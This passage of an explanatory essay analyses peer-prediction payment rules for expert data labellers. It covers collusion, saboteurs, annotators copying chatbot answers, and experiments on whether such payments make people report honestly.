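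The experts must not know beforehand which comparison the buyer will use each report for. Two careful experts match on the same report 80.6% of the time and on different reports 71.8% of the time, so each earns 8.8 cents on average. Someone who always says "sound" matches a careful colleague 83% of the time in both comparisons, and so earns nothing on average. If both always say "sound", each gains a dollar for matching on the same report and loses a dollar for matching on different ones. Flagging 17% of the reports at random also earns nothing on average.

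The 8.8 cents is the top line of Cohen's kappa for the same two experts. A general formula shows what it depends on. Let π be the share of reports that are flawed, h an expert's chance of flagging a flawed report and f the chance of flagging a sound one. The average payment is

2(h₁ − f₁)(h₂ − f₂)π(1 − π),

which here is 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.088. An expert who hides half of what they find earns half as much. The same happens to a careful expert whose colleague reads only half the reports and passes the rest, which seems unfair but follows from having no other standard. The payment also shrinks when flaws are rare. If 1% of the reports were flawed, two careful experts would earn less than a cent each, although finding those few flaws might matter more to the buyer.

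To make half an hour's reading worth $50, the buyer would have to add or subtract $567 instead of a dollar. Over 100 separate comparisons, bad luck would leave about 8% of careful experts with nothing or a loss. The buyer can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over all available pairs of different reports instead of picking one pair at random. A fixed payment on top would protect careful experts from a loss, but the buyer would also pay it to people who read nothing.

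Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for experts to make full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Their proof allows for experts of different ability, as long as everyone who tries does at least as well as a coin toss. It assumes that experts don't know who their colleagues are and so cannot coordinate their answers. The buyer doesn't need detailed knowledge of the prior.

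The uninformative equilibrium still exists. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) say in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* that it must exist under any rule that only compares people with each other. If a colleague reads nothing, h₂ equals f₂ and the formula gives zero however hard the first expert works, so the first expert has no reason to start reading. But when neither expert reads, they now earn nothing instead of the maximum. Dasgupta and Ghosh add that a few dependable people may be enough to get the others working, even if the buyer doesn't know who they are. If there is any chance that one of the people judging an item is honest and more accurate than a coin toss, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

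### Questions with more than two answers

Experts often rate on a scale, such as 1 to 5, where neighbouring grades are correlated. If one examiner gives an essay a 1, a colleague is more likely to give it a 1 and also more likely to give it a 2. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, both examiners could earn more by writing 1 whenever they thought the essay deserved a 1 or a 2, because their grades would match more often. The buyer could then no longer tell which essays deserved a 1 and which a 2.

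Shnayder and colleagues remove this temptation with correlated agreement. For every pair of answers i and j, the buyer works out

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j).

P(i, j) is the chance that two experts give answers i and j to the same item, and P(i)P(j) is the chance that they give them to different items. If Δᵢⱼ is positive, the buyer counts the two answers as agreeing, even if they are not identical. The rest of the procedure stays the same. In the flaw-review example, Δ is +0.044 when both experts flag a report (0.073 − 0.029) or both pass it, and −0.044 when they differ. Only identical verdicts count as agreeing here, so the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

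On the five-point scale, a 1 from one examiner might count as agreeing with a 1 or a 2 from the other, and a 2 might count as agreeing with a 1, 2 or 3. The examiners no longer need to change their grades to get credit for near misses. Honest reporting by both earns at least as much as any other pair of strategies, and more than any pair in which either examiner ignores the item. Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness.

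The problem appears in a dataset of 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades had the simple pattern that makes exact matching safe, and none of those with four or five grades did. Expert ratings of AI answers on a five-point scale probably look similar, so a buyer who pays for exact matches may teach the experts to use fewer grades.

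However, correlated agreement does not always reward fine distinctions. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of people labelling pictures of animals. If "ape" and "monkey" each make both labels more likely from a colleague, the two labels count as the same answer. Someone who can tell apes from monkeys then earns no more than someone who calls them all monkeys. About half of the course questions had grades that were interchangeable in this way. Two diagnoses that doctors often confuse could also be interchangeable, even though the buyer may be paying specialists precisely to tell them apart. No other rule that relies only on which answers tend to occur together can do better.

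If the buyer doesn't know in advance which answers go together, Shnayder and colleagues split the items in half, use the reports on one half to work out the signs of Δ, and apply those signs when scoring the other half. This stops experts from influencing the rule that determines their own pay on an item. It also takes more data, and the number of items that guarantees a good result grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so moving from two grades to five multiplies it by about 16.

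### Payment for shared information

Correlated agreement can also be interpreted as paying for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying each person for the mutual information between their reports and other people's. One of several ways to measure it is to add up the absolute values of all the Δᵢⱼ and halve the total. In the flaw-review example this gives (4 × 0.044)/2 = 0.088, which equals the average payment for honest work under correlated agreement.

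This explains why so many kinds of dishonesty fail. An expert who guesses, hides some flags or merges two grades is processing their signal before reporting it, and processing cannot add information about what the colleague saw. A suitable measure therefore never goes up when someone distorts their report. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) applies the idea to hospitals that sell labels for medical images, of which perhaps 90% are benign. Each hospital's payment is the estimated mutual information between its labels and another hospital's, so labelling every image benign would earn it nothing on average.

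But relabelling leaves the information intact. If two experts both swap "flag" and "pass", their verdicts match exactly as often as before and each still earns 8.8 cents a report. An expert who does this alone loses 8.8 cents a report. Shnayder and colleagues think people are unlikely to bother, since they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing. The buyer could also notice easily, because the experts would flag 83% of the reports, and could confirm the swap with a handful of reports whose answers are known.

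Relabelling is harmless in practice, but it shows a limit of the method. The payment depends on how much information the reports share, and the buyer cannot tell from the reports alone whether that information is about flaws. The proofs assume that each expert gets only one signal from an item. Experts who can also see how long a report is, or ask a chatbot about it, could coordinate on those signals instead.

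### How well specialist work fits the rules

The rules need different things from the work and from the people doing it:

| Rule | Readings per item | Items | What the buyer must know | What the experts must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 2 | 1 | That no answer is far more common than the rest | That colleagues probably agree with them |
| Miller and colleagues | 2 | 1 | How one verdict predicts another | The same as the buyer |
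| Bayesian truth serum | Many | 1 | Nothing about the prior | The same as each other |
| Witkowski and Parkes | 3 | 1 | Nothing about the prior | The same as each other |
| Correlated agreement | 2 | At least 3, all similar | Which answers go together | That colleagues' answers go together in the same way |

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a version of correlated agreement that needs only two items. Two items are enough for the mathematics to hold, but a payment based on so few would depend almost entirely on luck. Some specialist work never produces many more. The First Proof referees had only 39 proofs between them, on ten different problems, so no two referees could have read a long series of similar proofs.

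HealthBench's medical grading data look much better suited to correlated agreement, because two physicians graded almost every one of the 29,511 cases and had only two possible answers. The physicians would earn about 13 cents on average for each dollar at stake by agreeing more often than they would by chance.

Experts might earn some of those 13 cents without reading the replies, because the criteria differed. Suppose that in the flaw-review example, half the reports are short summaries, which are always sound, and half are long analyses, 20% of which are flawed. The share of flawed reports is still 10%, and careful experts still earn 8.8 cents a report. But someone who flags every analysis and passes every summary, without opening any, earns 7 cents when compared with a careful colleague. The rule pays for this because a report's type helps predict the colleague's verdict.

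The buyer can fix this by comparing analyses only with analyses and summaries only with summaries. The expert who judges reports by their type then earns nothing. Careful experts earn 15.7 cents on each analysis and nothing on the summaries, which contain no flaws to find. With many topics and levels of difficulty, however, each group may contain too few items. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) already pools data from all annotators, because there is seldom enough to estimate how each pair's answers are related. Pooling treats the annotators as interchangeable, which is a doubtful assumption for a cardiologist and a general practitioner.

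Specialists rarely share the same beliefs, and they are valuable partly because they know different things. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that a large and varied group can partly replace this assumption. If everyone's beliefs come from the same broad population, honesty is close to the best choice for each person, because a lie that suits one colleague's beliefs won't suit everyone's. This result is of little help to a buyer who can find only three neurosurgeons.

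Correlated agreement assumes less, since two experts can disagree about how common flaws are and still expect their verdicts to be positively correlated. It fails when their standards conflict. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) points out that people with opposite tastes should earn money for disagreeing. A buyer who didn't know that the three psychiatrists held different standards would penalise them for applying those standards consistently.

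Preference labels may suit this kind of scoring best. The buyer can shuffle the two answers so that the first is better about half the time. An expert who prefers the first answer then usually expects a colleague to prefer it too, so even under output agreement, honesty pays best if the colleague is also honest. Under correlated agreement, the GDPval graders, who agreed 71% of the time, would earn about 21 cents per comparison for each dollar at stake. But shuffling works only if experts can't tell at a glance which answer usually wins. GPT-4o lost seven comparisons out of eight, so anyone who recognised its style could have predicted most of their colleagues' choices without judging the work.

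None of these rules works as it stands for rubrics or model answers. Two lawyers drafting criteria for the same contract will almost never write the same sentence, so the buyer has no fixed list of answers to use when counting matches.

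## What happens when experts collude or copy the same AI?

Correlated agreement pays nothing to two experts who pass every report unread, but experts can still earn money without reading if they find something else to agree on. Two of them might collude by settling on a scheme in advance. A whole group might also gradually stop reading, without anyone proposing it, because each member finds that careful reading no longer pays. Or several experts might submit the same chatbot's answers, even if they have never heard of each other.

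### Collusion in a small field

Suppose two friends agree to flag every report whose word count is divisible by six. They flag about 17% of the reports, the same share as careful experts, so their totals look normal. Their verdicts always match on the same report and match 72% of the time on different reports. Under correlated agreement, each friend earns 28 cents a report, compared with 8.8 cents for honest work.

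The scheme pays only when the buyer compares the friends with each other. A friend who is compared with an honest colleague earns nothing on average, because word counts are unrelated to flaws. The standard defence is therefore to pick each expert's colleague at random, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* does. In a pool of 100 experts, each friend is compared with the other once in 99 comparisons on average, so the scheme earns 0.3 cents a report and honest work earns 8.7. On a panel of five, this happens a quarter of the time, so the scheme earns 6.9 cents and honest work earns 6.6, and the scheme also saves time.

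In a small specialism, the buyer may find only five experts. They may have trained together, and they can guess who else is on the project. The First Proof organisers found their referees through the people who wrote the problems, so two referees of the same proof could easily have known each other. Online platforms can hide names, but Katya's project at Mercor put several hundred contractors in one chat channel.

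Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, point out that some forms of collusion are easier to organise than others. Someone could use a public blog to tell everyone to give the same answer, but a scheme that gives each person a different role needs an organiser who knows who the participants are. They think this is often unrealistic online, but it is easy in a field of a dozen people.

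### Payments that resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings designed payments that make unanimous answers unprofitable. At least four experts have to read each item, and an expert earns most when all but one of the others agree with them. In the flaw-review example, the cheapest payments of this kind that make every false verdict cost at least a dollar on average are:

| Expert's verdict | No colleague flags | One flags | Two flag | All three flag |
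|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A few cents | $0 | $10.20 | $0 |
| Pass | $0 | $5.69 | $0 | A few cents |

Honest experts average $1.47 a report. If all four experts pass everything, they earn nothing, and any one of them who deviates gains a few cents. But to work out these amounts, the buyer has to know how common flaws are and how accurate the experts are. The buyer also has to pay for four readings.

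Four friends can still beat the rule by assigning roles. If one always flags and the other three always pass, the three earn $5.69 each and the fourth earns a few cents. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can prevent every such arrangement when the experts can plan together beforehand. They expect the fourth person to refuse, since that person would earn more if everyone were honest. That expectation is reasonable for strangers who meet once on a shopping website. But colleagues who review hundreds of reports together could take turns in the low-paid role and average about $4.27 each, almost three times the honest rate.

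If the experts compare notes after reading, no payment can make honesty the strictly better choice. If an expert already knows that exactly one of the three colleagues will flag a report, the payments for "flag" and "pass" are fixed, and one is at least as high as the other whatever the expert found. An ordinary conversation about a difficult case can therefore remove the incentive to be honest, even if nobody means to cheat.

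Collusion is easier to deter when only some of the experts take part. Jurca and Faltings simulated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 reports each. Protecting against collusion cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of the participants colluded, but above that the cost rose exponentially. If most participants collude, no payment can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do.

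One person who controls several accounts is harder to deter, because they care only about their total pay and can let one account lose money to help another. Payments can deter this even if one person submits all but one of the reports, but they can be very expensive. Checking identities is probably a better use of the money.

### Saboteurs who don't care about the money

Some experts may collude to damage the data rather than to earn more. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, ask whether the remaining experts would still have a reason to be honest. In their simplest method, each expert's payment is the estimated mutual information between their verdicts and those of one random colleague. The error allowed by the method's guarantee grows by about 4 cents per dollar at stake for every 1% of participants who are saboteurs. With 3% saboteurs, the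 error is 12 cents, which is more than the 8.8 cents that honest work earns in the flaw-review example, so the method guarantees nothing there.

A stronger method compares each expert with every other expert, using a few reports for each pair. An algorithm then estimates how two experts' verdicts are normally related, and limits how far any small group can distort the estimate. As the numbers of experts and reports grow, the saboteurs' effect on the other experts' incentives shrinks towards zero.

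However, the proof requires fewer than one participant in 900 to be a saboteur, so the buyer would need more than 900 experts before it allowed for even one. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that any improvement in the underlying algorithm would raise this limit, and the method may tolerate more sabotage in practice than they can prove. Even so, it was clearly not designed for small panels of specialists, such as neurosurgeons. It also does not punish the saboteurs and only protects the other participants' payments.

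In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) focus on recovering useful information from ratings that may be unreliable. In their model, some raters are reliable, but the manager doesn't know which, and the rest may report anything. They show that by personally judging a small number of items, the manager can identify almost all the good ones, and that the manager's workload does not grow with the number of raters.

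### How a group stops reading without agreeing to

Suppose the buyer puts $1,134 at stake on each report under correlated agreement. An expert whose colleagues are all careful earns an average of $100 for a reading that takes $50 worth of time. Then some colleagues get tired and approve everything without reading it. Comparisons with them pay nothing on average, so a careful expert earns $80 when 80% of the group still reads, and $50 when half does, which just covers the time. Below half, each person who gives up makes reading less worthwhile for the rest, until nobody reads.

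Everyone would be better off if they all started reading again, but an expert who did so alone would earn nothing. Paying more helps, because more experts then have to stop reading before the rest follow. At $567 a report, which just covers the cost of reading when everyone is careful, one expert stopping would be enough. The buyer does get a warning sign, since the share of flagged reports falls from 17% towards zero.

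A group that copies a chatbot gives no such warning, and it doesn't end up earning nothing.

### How often annotators use AI

Most of the evidence concerns crowdworkers writing free text, not specialists giving verdicts. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The experienced researchers may have run more studies, but some of the less experienced ones probably missed AI-written answers.

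These figures count researchers who saw at least one case, so they don't measure what share of workers use AI. For that share, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

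Specialists have more to lose than crowdworkers, but some also use AI to do their work, and contractors for AI developers have lost their jobs over it. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on two clues to detect this, a chatbot-like writing style and very fast completion. These clues are less useful when an expert only chooses "flag" or "pass", because the verdict has no writing style and the expert can wait before clicking.

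### What copying earns

Suppose a chatbot flags 20% of the reports in the flaw-review example. Two experts who copy it always give matching answers on the same report, and their answers on different reports match 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. Correlated agreement therefore pays each of them 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, or 32 cents, for doing no work, while careful experts earn 8.8 cents. The chatbot's answers are a cheap signal, meaning information that takes almost no effort to get and that several people can share.

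The 32 cents does not depend on how accurate the chatbot is. Suppose some experts copy the chatbot while others work carefully, and the chatbot flags 50 of the 100 flawed reports and 150 of the 900 sound ones. A copier compared with a careful colleague then earns 4.2 cents, because the chatbot is right often enough to agree with the colleague more than chance would predict. The careful colleague also earns only 4.2 cents from that comparison.

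Copying can therefore spread quickly. With random pairing in a large pool, copying pays better than careful work once about one expert in seven copies, ignoring the cost of the time spent reading. When that cost is included and $1,134 is at stake, a careful expert among careful colleagues nets $50 a report, and a lone copier nets $48. Copying then pays better as soon as 1% of the pool does it.

*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that no payment rule can avoid this problem if it uses only the experts' reports and has to work without information about how their signals are distributed. The paper gives the example of students who grade each other's essays by length, layout and spelling. Students in a large class might not all choose the same feature, but they would reach similar grades by combining several. They could also reach similar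 grades by using the same chatbot, without having to combine features themselves. The paper proposes comparing some of the work with a trusted evaluation.

### Paying only for what the chatbot cannot explain

Zhang and colleagues use a different source of outside information. The buyer cannot see who copied a chatbot, but can ask one the same questions. Their method, conditioned correlated agreement, pays experts for agreeing more than the chatbot's answers would explain. With two possible verdicts it works like this:

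1. The buyer asks a chatbot for a verdict on each report and sorts the reports into two piles, those it flags and those it passes.
2. The buyer applies correlated agreement within each pile, so the different reports used for the subtraction always come from the same pile.
3. The buyer averages the results within each pile and weights each pile by its share of all the reports.

With more than two possible answers, the buyer also has to work out separately for each pile which answers tend to go together.

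If two experts both copy the chatbot the buyer uses, they give the same verdict on every report in a pile. They always gain a dollar for matching on the same report and always lose a dollar for matching on different ones, so they earn exactly zero. A copier whose verdicts are compared with a careful colleague's also earns zero on average, because the copier's verdict never changes within a pile.

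Careful experts keep nearly all their pay. In the pile of 200 flagged reports, 50 (25%) are flawed, and two careful experts earn 18.4 cents per report. In the pile of 800 passed reports, 50 (6.25%) are flawed, and the experts earn 5.7 cents per report. Their average pay across both piles is 0.2 × 18.4 + 0.8 × 5.7 ≈ 8.3 cents per report.

| Two experts | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the chatbot |
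|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 8.8 cents | 8.3 cents |
| One careful, one copying | 4.2 cents | 0 |
| Both copying | 32 cents | 0 |

This result depends on the buyer having the answers that the experts copied. Suppose the buyer instead uses a different chatbot, which also flags 20% of the reports and agrees with the experts' chatbot on 96% of them. Copying then earns 7.5 cents. If the two chatbots agree on only 90%, copying earns 17 cents, about twice as much as careful work.

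A buyer who doesn't know which chatbot the experts use can calculate each expert's score once with each likely chatbot and keep the lowest. Someone who did the work should score well every time, while a copier should score badly at least once. Zhang and colleagues add that copying is less of a problem if each expert uses a different chatbot, because the copiers then agree less with one another and older methods can detect them.

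### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two sets of human labels. In the first, crowdworkers judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five people judging each comment. In the second, people used a five-point scale to compare two AI answers to the same prompt. Two ordinary annotators and two experts judged each of the 10,461 pairs.

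Nobody knew which of the original annotators had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues added cheaters of their own. They replaced up to a fifth of the annotators with cheaters who copied a language model's answers, and replaced others with cheaters who answered at random or who gave the most common answer 90% of the time. They then used AUC to measure how well each scoring method separated the cheaters from the original annotators. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

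These are the average results when the model was GPT-4 and the buyer also used GPT-4:

| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Estimated error rates | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The fourth column is a standard statistical method that estimates the right answers, uses them to estimate how often each person errs, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

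On the three kinds of comment label, conditioning adds only one or two points to ordinary correlated agreement. It helps much more with preferences, which are closer to what AI developers buy. When Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of cheaters, the conditioned method still reached about 0.77 in the bottom tenth of trials. All the other methods fell below 0.5, so they ranked cheaters above genuine annotators more often than not.

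The conditioned method does not always score highest. When the cheaters copied GPT-3.5 on the preference data, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.96 for estimating error rates. The buyer can save money by asking the chatbot about only some of the items. Half were usually enough for the conditioned method to outperform ordinary correlated agreement.

An average of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to recheck, but a weak basis for docking someone's pay. Some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues say that a few of them may also have cheated, and that others may have had unusually hard questions.

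### Where the assumptions fail

The full guarantee requires that, once the buyer has one set of AI answers, a second set adds almost no information about the truth or about a third set. This was false on real labels, even when all the answers came from the same model. A likely reason is that a single answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give it. If the model's answers vary between runs on some items but not on others, two further runs will still tend to agree with each other in ways that the buyer can't predict from a single run.

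A weaker condition is enough to deal with people who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest. After conditioning, two people who did the work must have more in common than two copiers do, or a copier and a worker. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of human annotators with pairs of models in 100 combinations of model and label type, and the human pairs had more in common in 99 of them.

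The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 answers shared more information (0.26) than two human annotators' answers did (0.23), even after the buyer had conditioned on a third set. Here the method would pay two copiers more than two honest people. It could still detect copiers in the simulations, presumably because at most a fifth of the annotators copied, so the scoring mostly compared copiers with humans. It would lose that protection if most of a team copied.

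The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and three of them are small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-4 was the strongest, and its copies were the hardest to catch on preferences. The method that estimates error rates scored 0.96 against GPT-3.5 cheaters but only 0.68 against GPT-4 cheaters. This is a bad sign for current use, because today's models are much stronger. A buyer should repeat the test with the chatbots that experts now use before basing pay on the scores. The simulated cheaters were also simpler than real people, who can change their behaviour when they learn how the buyer scores them.

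### Working first and then asking the chatbot

An expert can also read the report, ask a chatbot, and combine the two opinions. In the earlier case, the buyer's chatbot agrees with the experts' chatbot on 96% of the reports. If the two chatbots are equally accurate and differ on 6 of the flawed reports and 34 of the sound ones, two experts who each flag a report whenever they or their chatbot would flag it earn 9.7 cents each. Honest work earns 8.3 cents and pure copying 7.5, so the rule deters copying but pays experts more for combining opinions than for honest work.

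Zhang and colleagues set such strategies aside because they consider them complex, impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness. That seems too optimistic, since asking a chatbot for a second opinion is easy and natural, even for a conscientious doctor.

It may also improve the work. An expert who flags everything that either expert would flag finds 90 of the 100 flawed reports instead of 80, but raises 225 false alarms instead of 90. Whether this is better for the buyer depends on how much harm a missed flaw does.

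An expert could use the same chatbot more carefully, by rereading each report where the two disagree and flagging it only if they can confirm the problem. Suppose this uncovers the same ten extra flaws and adds no false alarms. If the buyer has the same chatbot's answers and compares this expert with a careful colleague who works alone, conditioned correlated agreement pays 9.3 cents, more than the 8.3 cents for working without help. An expert who adds the chatbot's flags to their own without checking them earns only 4.6 cents, so in this example the rule rewards checking the chatbot's findings and penalises deferring to it.

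But this works only because unaided colleagues can usually see the same flaws. If a chatbot pointed out a kind of mistake that no colleague notices, an expert who confirmed it and flagged the report would be right but would lose money for disagreeing with colleagues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if models become much better than people at a task, their method could reward mistakes that people share. They leave separating cheating from productive use of AI to future work.

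How much harm AI use does also depends on what the labels are for. Velutharambath and colleagues argue that it threatens studies of people's own judgements more than factual tasks or tasks meant for humans and AI together. A developer who wants to know which answer doctors prefer gains nothing from a doctor who passes on a chatbot's preference, but one who wants to find flawed reports might welcome the chatbot's help. Even then, a separate human verdict is more useful than one blended with the chatbot's, because the developer can query the chatbot at almost no cost and decide afterwards how to combine the two.

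A buyer could therefore ask for two verdicts, one before the expert consults any AI and one after, and apply the conditioned score only to the first. The buyer couldn't be sure that the expert had kept to that order, but allowing AI for the second verdict gives experts less reason to hide using it for the first. Nine of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use learnt of it because workers volunteered the information, which workers are unlikely to do if they expect to lose their pay for any use of AI.

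## Do people paid this way report more honestly in experiments?

The payment rules assume that people work out which answer pays best and then give it. Several experiments have tested this, with mixed results. Many participants who saw exactly how much each answer would pay used the information to agree on a false answer. Participants usually became somewhat more honest when told only that honesty would pay, but it is often unclear whether the money caused the change.

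### A game that players learnt to beat

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house, and each child secretly receives one sweet. In half the houses 20% of the sweets are M&M's, and in the other half 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child then tells a clown which sweet they got. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to what the others say. The sweet represents an expert's signal, and the child's claim represents the expert's report.

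Groups of three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus their average winnings per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
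| Match one other player, with more for "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% all "M&M's", about 5% all honest |
| Match one other player, with equal pay for both answers | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all "gummy bears", under 4% all honest |
| Compare with three players, where a lone dissenter gains | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% three against one, none all honest |
| Compare with three players, with little pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% all "M&M's", none all honest |

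The two rules for groups of four follow Jurca and Faltings' method for making unanimous answers unprofitable. The rules stopped most players from giving unanimous answers but didn't make the players honest. Under the rule that rewarded a lone dissenter, more than half the players seemed to answer almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what paid best.

One dishonest player is enough to stop a game from counting as honest, so the last column makes people look less honest than they were. But under three of the rules, only 15–20% of players were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues don't give this figure for the rule with equal pay. In a comparison group, where people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

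This comparison is unfair to peer prediction in some ways. Players got their signal without any work, so those on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying, whereas an expert on flat pay can save half an hour by not reading the report. Players also kept the same partners for the whole game, while a buyer can change partners for every item. The people on flat pay never saw anyone else's claims, so pay was not the only difference between the groups. Gao and colleagues limit their warning to cases where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. They also did not test correlated agreement, which pays nothing for unanimous answers.

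### Promising that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying, careless or mistaken. The researchers told some participants that a method invented by an MIT professor and published in *Science* would score their answers, and that truthful people would score higher on average. They just asked the others to be honest. Half of each group also earned extra money for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

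In the first experiment, 133 people took part in university laboratories. The third with the highest truth serum scores won $25 each, while in the comparison groups a random third won the same amount. In the second experiment, 117 students took part online and saw after each item what they had earned. These are the shares of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
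|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the answers | 20% | 24% |
| Extra money for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and extra money for each item recognised | 14% | 16% |

Truth serum removed almost all of the extra false claims that the money had encouraged, and recognition of real items hardly changed. But truth serum couldn't correct honest mistakes. In the second experiment, more than half the students in the truth serum group still claimed to know "interjunction", an invented term that closely resembles "interjection".

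People in the first experiment didn't see their scores until the end, so only the promise can have influenced them. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, in which the researcher tells participants that honesty pays but doesn't explain how. The method would work just as well if no formula existed, as long as people believed one did.

Under truth serum, unlike a proper scoring rule, honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest too, which a buyer can't guarantee. Lehmann warns that if people learn this, they may stop trusting instructions that say honesty pays best. Contractors might learn it from their payslips.

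Explaining the formula has drawbacks too. Students in Danz and colleagues' experiment gave more false answers when they saw the odds of winning. Gao and colleagues explained their payments well enough that 79% of the people who tried their comprehension quiz eventually passed, but many players then used what they had learnt to coordinate. Weaver and Prelec say that the details may confuse people or encourage them to game the system.

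### Separating the message from the money

In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people by truth serum without telling them how it worked or asking them to be honest. Participants saw only what they earned after each answer. Overall, they claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier comparison group and 13% in the group that had also heard the promise. False claims became less common as the survey went on. In the last quarter they were rarer than in either earlier group, although only the difference from the comparison group was larger than chance would easily explain.

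This is evidence that money alone can make people more careful once they have seen enough payments. However, the payments came from the scores in the second experiment, so the 27 participants could not change what each answer paid and were in effect learning which answers paid well. Gao and colleagues' players could change what an answer paid by coordinating, as real experts could if the buyer scored them against each other.

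In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had people report their own coin tosses and dice rolls and paid more for heads and high numbers. According to Lehmann, people exaggerated less when they were promised that honesty would pay, and showing them their scores after each report had little further effect. Lehmann also points out that the task is a poor test of truth serum, since people had no reason to toss the coin at all.

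Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier study in which truth serum had changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions. They divided 706 people in the UK into four groups:

- One group received only the basic payment of £1.15.
- Another heard that the best third of responses would earn an extra £1, with no mention of truth.
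- A third group received no bonus but predicted other people's answers while giving their own.
- The last group made the same predictions, heard the truth serum message and could also win the £1.

The truth serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the basic pay group's on any of the seven questions, though one difference came very close (p = 0.007006, against a threshold of 0.007). The extra money made no significant difference either, and the predictions changed the answers to one question. Schoenegger and Verheyen treat this as a failed replication, but they don't rule out small effects.

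People may have had nothing to gain by lying about these questions, which asked for their views on matters such as torture and free choice. Lehmann describes a similar result for questions about people's own health and well-being. The truth serum message made no difference to their answers unless the researchers had preselected one. People tended to keep the preselected answer, and the message slightly weakened that tendency.

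The message has had larger effects where people wanted to look generous. In Weaver and Prelec's last experiment, 44% voted to give $4 each to an arts fund in a binding vote and 76% in a hypothetical one. With truth serum, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But in another donation study that Lehmann reviews, the hypothetical figure fell only from 81% to 66%, compared with 40% in a real vote. The message worked only on women and inexperienced participants in that study. If that pattern holds more widely, a promise may have little influence on experienced contractors.

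### When a good answer takes effort

An AI developer usually has more reason to worry about carelessness than about boasting. There is some evidence that the promise also reduces carelessness, since the people who heard it in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment spent 14% longer on the questionnaire.

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Without a bonus, the workers' average was off by about 1.1. When the instructions falsely suggested that such pictures contained 60 devices on average, the error rose to 5.6. Hiring more workers would not remove this error, because the hint biased them all in the same direction. A chatbot's draft verdict could affect a panel of doctors in the same way.

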